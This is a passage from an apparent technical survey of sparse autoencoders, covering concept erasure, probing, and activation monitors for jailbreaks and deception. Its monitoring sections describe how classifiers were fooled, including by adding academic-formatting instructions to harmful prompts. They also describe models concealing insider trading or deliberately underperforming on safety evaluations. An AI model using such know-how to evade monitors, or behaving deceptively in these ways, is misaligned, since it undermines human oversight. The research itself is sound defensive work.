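In the extreme case, the sensitive attribute and the target match perfectly in the training data. Marks and colleagues created this situation in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) to test whether a person could repair a classifier by deleting SAE latents. Using biographies of male professors and female nurses, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of the small language model Pythia-70M to distinguish the two professions. The labels do not indicate whether the task is to recognise profession or gender.

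Their procedure is called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming:

1. Estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's decisions, and keep those with a substantial effect.
2. Have a person inspect these latents, using texts that activate them strongly and the words they make more likely.
3. Set the latents that seem irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those latents still off.

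The first step produced 67 latents. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including one that responded to female-related words in biographies of women, and kept others, such as one for words related to nursing.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender accuracy" is how often the prediction matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

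| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Best 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without any additional labels. The concept bottleneck classifies a text using only its similarity to 20 keywords chosen by the researchers, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The neuron baseline did much worse than SHIFT, even though the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by using the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove. They could not run SHIFT on neurons because hardly any of the relevant neurons were interpretable.

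This is one of the clearest cases in which monosemantic features made a task possible. But it is a small case, involving two professions, one confounding attribute and a model simple enough for a person to inspect every important latent.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model and extended the test to the larger Gemma-2-2B. Removing up to 50 latents from a single SAE again made biased classifiers more accurate. Their aim was to compare SAEs with one another, so they did not test whether SAEs beat other ways of removing a concept. (SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, includes a version of this task.)

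### Erasing a concept directly

The natural alternative to SHIFT is linear concept erasure, which removes a labelled concept from the activations without an SAE. Belrose and colleagues describe a widely used method in *LEACE* (2023). They proved that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. For gender, the condition is

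$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{woman}] = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{man}]$$

LEACE meets this condition with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by average squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ then picks out the direction in which the rescaled group averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the scaling. Subtracting the result from the original activations removes the difference between the group averages. With two groups, the method removes a single direction, and fitting it requires only averages and covariances.

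Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on biographies, using the language model BERT and the full range of professions in the data set. For each profession, they compared the share of women and the share of men whom the profession classifier recognised correctly. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

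We can't compare these figures with SHIFT's, because the models and tasks differ. Marks and colleagues did not run linear erasure, arguing that it needs labelled data in which the unwanted signal and the target don't always coincide. In their training set, the gender and profession labels are identical, so erasing one would erase the other. However, someone who already suspects that gender is the unwanted signal could fit the eraser on other texts with gender labels. SHIFT's distinctive advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted signal in advance. The experiment does not show that SAE latents are better than linear erasure at removing a signal that is already known.

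### Why erasure can damage the task

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the target and the attribute are correlated, linearly erasing the attribute from the whole data set must either remove all linear information about the target or leave linear information about the attribute among examples with the same target.

Suppose there are equally many nurses and professors, and 80% of the nurses but only 20% of the professors are women. A score of 1 for nurses and 0 for professors treats both genders alike, but it averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Erasure requires equal averages. One way to achieve this is to subtract 0.6 from every woman's score:

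| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1 |
| Professors | −0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The averages now match, but female nurses score lower than male nurses, so anyone who knows the profession can infer gender from the score. Female nurses are also harder to distinguish from male professors, because the difference between their scores has fallen from 1 to 0.4. This may be why the gap returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier, since LEACE does not equalise men and women within each profession.

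He and colleagues studied the problem as one of privacy, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. They compared LEACE with a variant that equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a pneumothorax. All the scores below are AUROCs.

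| Task | Original | LEACE | Separate erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detect tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The variant avoided about three quarters of the accuracy loss for linear classifiers and left about as much information about the tube. Its advantage depends on a strong correlation between the two attributes. On CelebA, a data set of celebrity photographs, it clearly helped only for the most strongly associated pairs of attributes, and the average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It also needs enough labelled examples of every combination of attributes, including rare ones such as a tube without a pneumothorax.

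Neither method gives much protection against nonlinear classifiers. On CelebA, small neural networks still recovered the erased attribute after LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.86–0.90. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that stronger erasure often requires removing many dimensions, which can make the representation less useful for other tasks.

### Removing bias with sparse autoencoders

SAEs might make erasure more precise by isolating the directions that represent a concept. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They wanted searches to return men and women in the same proportions as in the data set. On CelebA, they also measured how well a classifier could still recognise hair colour in the group where it did worst.

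The standard SAE approach identifies the 16 latents most relevant to gender and subtracts their contribution from the image's representation. The researchers instead train a gender classifier on these latents, use its weights to combine the latents' encoder directions into a single direction, and remove that direction from the original representation.

In the table, imbalance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the gender mix of the top 500 search results and that of the data set, so lower is better.

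| Method | CelebA: imbalance | CelebA: worst-group AUROC | FairFace: imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.114 | 0.755 | 0.130 |
| Subtract SAE latents | 0.260 | 0.521 | 0.057 |
| Remove SAE-derived direction | 0.079 | 0.752 | 0.048 |
| Remove direction learned from raw representations | 0.146 | 0.754 | – |
| OrthoProj | 0.071 | – | 0.340 |
| BendVLM | 0.019 | – | 0.010 |
| SAE-derived direction and BendVLM | 0.010 | – | 0.008 |

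On CelebA, subtracting latents worsened the imbalance and reduced hair-colour recognition almost to the level of guessing. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that the latents for "male" and "female" also represent general human characteristics, including hair. Another way of selecting latents reduced the imbalance to 0.061, but hair-colour recognition remained poor. Deleting a latent can therefore be harmful even if the latent responds mainly to one concept.

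The SAE-derived direction worked better than one learned from the raw representations. The researchers' explanation is essentially the helpful-bias argument, since their gender classifier could use only 16 latents.

The SAE-derived direction compares less favourably with methods that don't use an SAE. OrthoProj and BendVLM change the representation of the search text instead of the image. OrthoProj did slightly better than the SAE-derived direction on CelebA and much worse on FairFace. BendVLM, which also uses information about the particular search, did far better on both. Adding the SAE-derived direction to BendVLM reduced the imbalance further, although the improvement on FairFace was within the margin of error.

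The combined result suggests that an SAE can help with debiasing even when other methods are stronger on their own. But Bărbălau and colleagues did not include LEACE, which also removes a single direction when there are two groups and doesn't require training an SAE for each new model.

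## Detecting known concepts in text

An SAE latent can serve as a detector as well as a target for deletion. To find texts about basketball, someone could look for a latent that responds to basketball and flag every text that activates it. But people who want a detector usually have some labelled examples and can train an ordinary probe instead. For this purpose, an SAE is worth using only if it outperforms the probe or matches it with fewer labels.

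Some single latents are very good detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best one for each of their tasks in an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o then wrote a description of each latent:

| Task | Description of the best latent (shortened) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a living room | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms and parlours | 0.999 |
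| Concerns Italy | Names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 |
| Is fake news | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | 0.968 |
| Names a basketball player | Basketball teams, players and terms | 0.943 |
| Is spam | Text messaging | 0.907 |
| Names an actor | Well-known actors and film personalities | 0.830 |

Some of these latents don't represent the concept in the task. The ones for conspiracy theories and text messaging respond to something that often accompanies fake news or spam, so they would probably miss examples without it. The description of the Italy latent seems to be wrong. The researchers infer that the latent does respond to Italian concepts because it picks out Italian subjects so accurately.

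### A comparison on 113 data sets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a piece of code is in Python, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They wanted a wide range so that they would not test only the concepts that suit SAEs.

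Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents, chosen by the gap in average strength between the two classes. The competition consisted of five methods that use the model's raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the main directions in which the activations vary
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar training examples
- boosted decision trees
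- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

Logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

The researchers ran every task at layer 20 of the model because the baselines did best there, which may have put the SAE probes at a disadvantage. A concept might have its own latent at a different layer, and the wrong layer would hurt a probe restricted to a few latents more than a baseline that can combine hundreds of weak indicators. But the researchers also used test results under ordinary conditions to choose the SAEs and values of $k$ for the harder tests, which gave the SAE probes a slight advantage.

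### The quiver of arrows

Practitioners can add SAE probes to their existing toolkit of methods and use whichever method has the highest AUROC on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared toolkits with and without SAE probes, a procedure they call a "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow.

For example, suppose three methods have these scores on one data set:

| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
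|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Small neural network | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| SAE probe | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Without the SAE probe, the practitioner selects logistic regression and scores 0.88 on the test data. If the SAE probe is available, they select it and score 0.86, so adding it lowers the test score by 0.02. The neural network would have been the best choice, but the practitioner could not have known that from the validation scores. If the SAE probe had scored 0.89 on validation, the practitioner would have kept logistic regression and the difference would have been zero.

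The procedure can work against SAE probes. Adding several at once gives each a chance to do well on the validation data by luck, and a probe chosen by luck tends to do worse on the test data. The researchers acknowledge this, but it does not explain their negative result. The best SAE probe still did worse than the best baseline when they compared the two directly under ordinary conditions.

### Ordinary and difficult conditions

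Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to perform worse than ordinary probes when there are plenty of balanced, correctly labelled examples, because an SAE discards some of the information in the activations. They hoped that starting from meaningful latents would outweigh this loss when an ordinary probe is hard to train. They therefore tested small training sets, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data that differ systematically from the training data. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

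The result for small training sets is the most informative, because the theory predicts a benefit there. With only a few examples, most methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. The procedure therefore selected SAE probes most of the time, but they did not improve test results overall.

SAE probes beat the baselines on some individual data sets. An earlier post by Kantamneni and Engels, written after a two-week project, reported that SAE probes won in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. The two later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative" and that SAE probes were not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. The occasional wins would be useful only if practitioners could predict when they would happen, and validation data did not make that possible.

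The results were similar for classes of unequal size. The procedure selected SAE probes more often as one class became rarer, but this did not improve test scores. When some labels were wrong, SAE probes had the highest test score on a fair number of data sets but did worse as the share of wrong labels rose.

The predicted benefit may not have appeared because most of these concepts seem to be spread over many latents, whereas Ng's theorem implies a large saving in labels when only a few features are relevant. On almost all the data sets, accuracy kept rising, usually smoothly, as the researchers increased $k$, the number of latents in each probe, from 1 to 512. Less sparse SAEs, which have more active latents per token, also usually produced better probes, while the total number of latents made little difference.

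Results were similar with a different model and with newer SAEs. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes again did not outperform the baselines under ordinary conditions or with scarce data, unequal classes or wrong labels, although they had a clearer advantage on a few data sets than they did on Gemma. The researchers also used the smaller Gemma-2-2B to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The later designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

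### A latent that knew only English

A nearly perfect detector can fail when the data shift. For the "living room" task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained an SAE probe on English texts and tested it on French translations. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When they translated the phrase "living room" into 15 languages, the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it did not activate at all on the French one.

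The latent may well have had a single meaning, but that meaning was closer to an English phrase than to a type of room. Someone who read only its description would have expected it to work in French. No other latent made up for the failure. Of the eight the researchers examined, the best scored 0.65 in French and three scored below 0.5.

The team also considered whether the probe failed because it had relied on irrelevant latents. They gave descriptions of the latents to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which ranked them by relevance to the task, and then they removed the least relevant ones. This improved the results on shifted data for two of the three data sets they report, but the improvement was small compared with the drop caused by the shift. (The ranking was imperfect, too. The latent that did best in French had a description about laboratory equipment, and o1 ranked it last.)

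Removing irrelevant latents had worked much better for Marks and colleagues' classifier of professors and nurses, because the main problem there was an unwanted cue and the latents for the professions worked properly. In the living-room task, the relevant latent itself stopped working, and removing other latents cannot fix that.

### Reading every token

One objection to these results is that the SAE probes used only the latents at the last token of each text. The model carries some information forward from earlier tokens, but a latent that fires on a word in the middle of a text may be inactive by the end. Probes can instead pool the latents over the whole text, for instance by max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation on any token.

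Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), found a small advantage for SAEs when they trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. With max-pooling, SAE latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on prompts generated by a language model. Raw activations did slightly better on a data set labelled "human". The researchers described these results as preliminary and raw activations as a strong baseline.

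Their largest gain came on prompts they had translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, which writes data as letters and digits. The SAE classifier scored 0.96 and the raw classifier 0.90. This result may differ from the living-room result because the biology classifier could draw on many latents and the researchers had trained its SAE on extra biology text. Some of those latents probably responded to dangerous biology in several languages. The size of the gain is uncertain because it comes from one subject area.

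The same study shows that an SAE classifier can be as easy to mislead as a raw one. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their SAE classifier treated a latent for academic formatting instructions as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. They added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts in three different wordings, and both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Using latents made the weakness easy to find but did not prevent it, because the instructions were associated with harmless prompts in the training data.

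Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the SAE advantage came from a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations as well as the latents, taking the highest value of each coordinate across the tokens. This makes sense for latents, which each have their own meaning, but much less for raw coordinates. In the earlier toy layer, a token about poetry has the activation $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and a token about arithmetic has $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Max-pooling a text that contains both gives $(-0.5, 0.87)$, the same result as for poetry alone, so the information about arithmetic is lost. Max-pooling the latents keeps both concepts at full strength.

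A fairer baseline learns which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention-pooled probe, which has two lists of weights, $q$ and $v$. For a text whose tokens have the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t\,(x_t \cdot v) \qquad \text{where} \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{s=1}^{n} e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The weights $v$ measure how much each token looks like the concept, and $q$ determines how much attention the token gets. Suppose a text has three tokens and only the middle one is offensive. That token has $x \cdot q = 3$ and $x \cdot v = 4$, and both values are zero for the other two. The middle token gets 91% of the attention, so the text's score is about 3.6. A plain average over the tokens would give 1.3, and applying $v$ to the last token alone would give zero.

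Upgrading to this probe cut the win rate of max-pooled SAE probes from 19.6% of data sets to 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% when both sides read only the last token. The researchers describe a random sample of 60 data sets but list scores for 46, and the percentages match nine, four and one wins out of 46. These counts are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but pooling clearly accounts for a large part of the SAE probes' apparent advantage.

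The benefit of pooling varies a lot across data sets. The SAE column in this table gives the score of whichever of the six SAE probes did best on the test data, which favors the SAE probes.

| Task | Baseline, last token | Best SAE probe | Attention-pooled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happiness in tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
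| Digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| Neither implied nor contradicted | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

On three of the first four tasks, attention pooling beats the SAE probe or comes within 0.002 of it. The SAE probe keeps a lead on digestive disease, where every method does badly. Comparing the SAE probe only with the last-token baseline would have suggested that SAEs help on all four tasks. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says this happened repeatedly. An early result would favour SAEs, and the improvement would disappear when they worked hard on the baseline. Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

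### Using all the latents

Another reply is that selecting 16 or 128 latents discards too much information. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used every latent. They added up each latent's strength over all the tokens in a text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the results. For example, a latent with a strength of 0.3 on each of four tokens has a total of 1.2 and counts as present, but with only three such tokens its total is 0.9 and it counts as absent.

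They tested this on three Gemma 2 models, mostly with safety-related tasks such as recognising toxic messages. They measured macro F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly with the share of relevant texts found, averaged over the classes. The SAE classifiers scored above 0.8 and generally beat both a linear probe on the last token and a classifier based on weighted word counts. On toxic messages in several languages, the SAE classifiers scored 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for the last-token probe and 0.75–0.80 for classifiers that used only a few selected latents.

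Gallifant and colleagues suggest they got better results than Kantamneni and colleagues because they kept all the latents. This fits the finding that accuracy rises with $k$. But their SAE classifier read the whole text while the probe on raw activations read only the last token, the same imbalance that inflated the SAE win rate in the pooling test. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that replacing pooled latents with ones and zeros made their SAE probes worse. Without an attention-pooled probe on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the SAE rather than from reading more tokens.

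Classifiers trained on English and tested on Spanish, Russian or German had F1 scores 15–20% lower than classifiers trained on the test language. In a wider comparison of transfer between languages, classifiers that used all the latents had the highest peak scores, but those that used a few selected latents had a better average and varied less. Someone who needs a detector for a language without labelled examples would probably care more about the average.

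Gallifant and colleagues also tried to predict whether the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma model would answer a question correctly. With the correct background passage, their classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8, and the score dropped by about 20% when the researchers altered the passage. Classifiers using latents from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted the larger model's success about as well as those using the larger model's own latents. The researchers see this as promising for using smaller models to oversee larger ones. The result also suggests that the classifiers relied mainly on properties of the question and passage that any model in this family can represent, and less on anything specific to the larger model's reasoning.

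### One latent against one raw coordinate

Latents may have a narrower advantage that comparisons with a full linear probe miss. If each latent is closer to a single concept than a raw coordinate is, a classifier that can use only one coordinate at a time should do better with latents. Bricken and colleagues found some support for this when decision trees trained on latents beat trees trained on raw activations, although both did worse than logistic regression. A tree with only a few latents is also easy to read, so it may suit someone who values an explanation more than accuracy.

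Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, reached the opposite result with an even simpler classifier. They used three language models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, and three data sets that label texts by emotion, news topic or film review sentiment. For each label, they chose the single best latent on 600 texts and measured its AUROC on another 1,200. They did the same with single raw coordinates, after rotating the model's final activations to line up with the directions its output layer uses.

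The raw coordinates beat the average score of the trained SAEs in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.1838. These SAEs were of a new type that removes the output layer's unequal scaling of different directions before training. The 18 settings provide less evidence than 18 independent comparisons would, because they consist of nine pairs of model and data set, each tested at two levels of SAE sparsity, with the same raw score at both levels.

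The SAE detectors were always chosen from 1,024 latents, while the raw-coordinate detectors were chosen from 896, 960 or 1,024 coordinates, depending on the model. Having more candidates raises the chance of finding a good detector, so the difference should have helped the SAEs if it mattered, but it also makes it slightly more likely that the chosen detector did well on the 600 selection texts only by chance.

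We think the size of the SAEs is a more serious limitation. With 1,024 latents for about as many dimensions, they had little or no room for the extra concepts that a layer represents in superposition, and they were trained on only 2,400 texts per data set. The SAE that contained the living-room latent had more than a hundred times as many latents, and the best latent in an SAE that large might still beat raw coordinates. But Xiao and Wilson's result does show that training for sparsity can produce worse single-concept detectors than a simple rotation of the original activations, so anyone who reports a good latent should also report the best raw coordinate.

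## Monitoring for harmful requests, deception and personal data

A company that offers a language model to the public often needs detectors that run on live traffic, for example to catch requests for help with a cyberattack, answers in which the model deceives its user, or messages that contain someone's home address. Having a second language model check every conversation can be accurate but takes a lot of compute. A probe takes much less, because it uses activations that the monitored model has to compute anyway.

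The messages a monitor checks in use often differ from its training data. People find new ways to disguise harmful requests, and privacy rules can keep a company from training on real messages. DeepMind's team expected SAE probes to do better than linear ones under these conditions.

### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests from the layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model from Google. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in text meant to get past a model's refusals, and turned some harmful-looking texts into harmless tasks, for example by asking the model only to count the words.

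The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set 1,014. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with disguises and harmless tasks that did not appear in training. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on the validation data, but clearly worse on the out-of-distribution data.

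The SAE probes originally used SAEs that had not been trained on real chat responses. Fine-tuning these SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked no better, and neither did adding the probes' own prompts to the SAE's training data. Max-pooling the latents over the whole prompt worked only slightly better than reading them at the token that marks the end of the user's message. The researchers suspect that the model gathers information about the request at that token.

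The SAE probe did worse than the linear probe on this test. The test could not have shown an advantage for SAEs, because the linear probe already scored 0.999.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A probe on 20 latents could fail because 20 are too few, or because the SAE has discarded information that no choice of latents can restore. To find out whether the SAE had lost information, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation $x$. By the decoder formula, the score of such a probe is

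$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = \big(w \cdot b^{dec} + b\big) + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\big(w \cdot W^{dec}_i\big)$$

A probe on the reconstruction is a linear classifier on all the latents, in which latent $i$ has the weight $w \cdot W^{dec}_i$. If it does worse than a probe on $x$, the cause cannot be that too few latents were selected. The table shows how much AUROC the probe lost when it used the reconstruction.

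| SAE | Training data | Test data like the training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On shifted data, a loss of 0.048 means the probe misranks about 49 in every 1,000 pairs of examples instead of one. On familiar data, the loss is negligible. The reconstruction apparently keeps enough information to separate familiar examples but loses some of the information that remains useful after the shift.

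An SAE can lose a useful signal even when its reconstructions are good. Suppose one direction in the activations represents a text's topic and has a variance of 100. A second direction has a value of +0.5 for harmful requests and −0.5 for an equal number of harmless ones, so its variance is 0.25. An SAE that drops the second direction still accounts for 99.75% of the variance, but no classifier can recover the distinction from its output. Training only for reconstruction and sparsity does little to preserve such a direction.

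Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (2026), gives this explanation for a much larger gap. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. Rahman's benchmark, SAEGuardBench, compares eight ways of detecting jailbreaks on six data sets and four models:

| Model | AUROC with raw activations | AUROC with SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
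| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The gap remained when Rahman used other layers, wider SAEs or nonlinear classifiers. In an analysis of safety-related directions, one direction accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstructions but 58% in what the SAE left out. The result for Llama-3.1-8B probably needs a further explanation, because its score of 0.477 is slightly worse than guessing. This suggests that the SAE was of very little use on this task or that the probe had learned cues that did not carry over.

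A classifier given both the SAE latents and the raw activations achieved 88–106% of the performance of a probe on the raw activations alone, depending on the model. If the latents made much useful information easier to read, the combination should have beaten the raw probe consistently. At the low end of that range, adding the latents made detection worse, even though the classifier could have ignored them. The extra coordinates presumably gave it more accidental patterns to fit.

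Rahman therefore recommends detecting harmful prompts with raw activations and using the SAE only to explain the prompts that the detector flags. The raw-activation detector scored 0.957 on jailbreak data sets it was not trained on. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active SAE latents had a label related to safety. These labels are useful to a person reviewing flagged prompts, but they describe the prompt and may have little to do with why the detector flagged it.

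### Misleading cues among the latents

Smith and colleagues also consider explanations other than information loss. They divide what a probe can learn into noise (patterns that hold only in the training examples), spurious correlations and true signal. Both kinds of probe had learned to ignore noise, since both did almost perfectly on new examples of the type they were trained on. The difference in their performance on shifted data must therefore come from how much each relied on spurious correlations instead of the true signal.

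The researchers suggest that harmful intent may not be a basic concept, that the SAE may have failed to learn it, or that the latents may represent spurious cues just as well as the true signal. In the last case, restricting a probe to a few latents would not particularly favor the right ones. They guess that several of these explanations apply.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found direct evidence of spurious cues in a study of 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts from 18 data sets. Six of the data sets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could often get the right answer by recognising where a prompt came from. Fomin tested for this by holding out one whole data set at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of a raw linear probe fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on held-out data sets, where the SAE probe reached 0.838.

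To identify the latents responsible, Fomin measured how much each latent's weight in the classifier depended on a single data set. If $w_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without data set $i$, the retention score is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

For example, suppose a latent for email formatting has a weight of −2.0, so its activation counts as strong evidence that a prompt is harmless. If the weight shrinks to −0.1 when a collection of office emails is left out, the latent's retention is 0.05, which means it was mainly identifying that collection. A latent with a retention near 1 has about the same weight whichever data set is left out.

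Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the most important latents were shortcuts of this kind. A classifier could identify a prompt's source data set with 96.6% accuracy from SAE latents, compared with 89% from raw activations, so the SAE had made this misleading information easier to extract. Fomin took the raw activations from layer 31 and the latents from layer 27. This difference does not explain why the raw probe performed better, because raw activations from layer 27 did slightly better than those from layer 31.

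The retention score is a good example of how interpretable latents help, because a person can look up what a low-retention latent responds to, which is much harder with a raw coordinate. But standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions that identify data sets, did not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data.

### Detecting deception

A monitor for deception has to detect answers that the model has reason to think are false or misleading. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them in situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses,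 the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. The linear probes also did better than the SAE probes the team tried, a result that Smith and colleagues cite.

Linear probes for deception have been less reliable in later tests. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used data sets from the Apollo study with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other kinds of deception. It scored 0.874 when the model had to confirm its account of an insider trade, 0.706 on the model's original report of the trade, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

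They then restricted the probe to a few principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most. A language model read the examples at both extremes of each of the top 100 components, described the contrast, and rated how likely that contrast was to carry over to other situations. The researchers kept the 19 components that twice received the highest rating. For comparison, they searched for the best components using labelled examples of the deception they were testing, which a real monitor would not have.

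| Test | All coordinates | 19 components chosen by description | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing the 19 components with the highest variance worked much less well on both tests. The experiment covers only one model and one training set, but it supports part of the helpful-bias argument, because a probe restricted to a few well-chosen directions generalized better than one that could use all directions. However, these directions were principal components rather than SAE features. Principal components take very little computation to find, so this simpler restriction is worth trying before crediting an SAE probe's robustness to the SAE.

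Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared raw activations with SAE latents. They trained classifiers for Gemma-2-27B on 1,000 examples of a chatbot inventing, omitting or exaggerating facts, then tested them on four other types of lie. The SAE had about 131,000 latents. The last two columns show results from a more favourable test. In it, the researchers asked the model whether its answer had been deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and trained a probe at that point using half of the test data.

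| Type of lie | Raw | SAE | Raw, trained on this type | SAE, trained on this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding what it knows of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers on hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Raw activations and SAE latents give similar results throughout, so information loss in the SAE explains little of the failure. The probes fail mainly because a direction learned from one type of lie does not generalize to another. In the last row, the probe tends to rate lies as more honest than truthful answers. Using SAE latents did not prevent this.

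### Asking the model before probing it

The follow-up question about deception is an example of prompted probing, which OpenAI researchers tested on a wider range of tasks. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe the method roughly as follows:

1. Put a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and ask for a yes or no.
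2. Run the model on the passage and the question.
3. Apply a linear probe to the activations at the last token, instead of using the model's answer.

The researchers hypothesize that the question causes the model to collect the relevant information at the last token, where a probe can find it with few labels. This requires another run of the model. Putting the question after the passage reduces the added computation, because the model processes the passage only once for any number of questions. With a 2,000-token passage and ten 40-token questions, it processes about 2,400 tokens. If each question came first, it would process the passage ten times, for a total of about 20,400 tokens.

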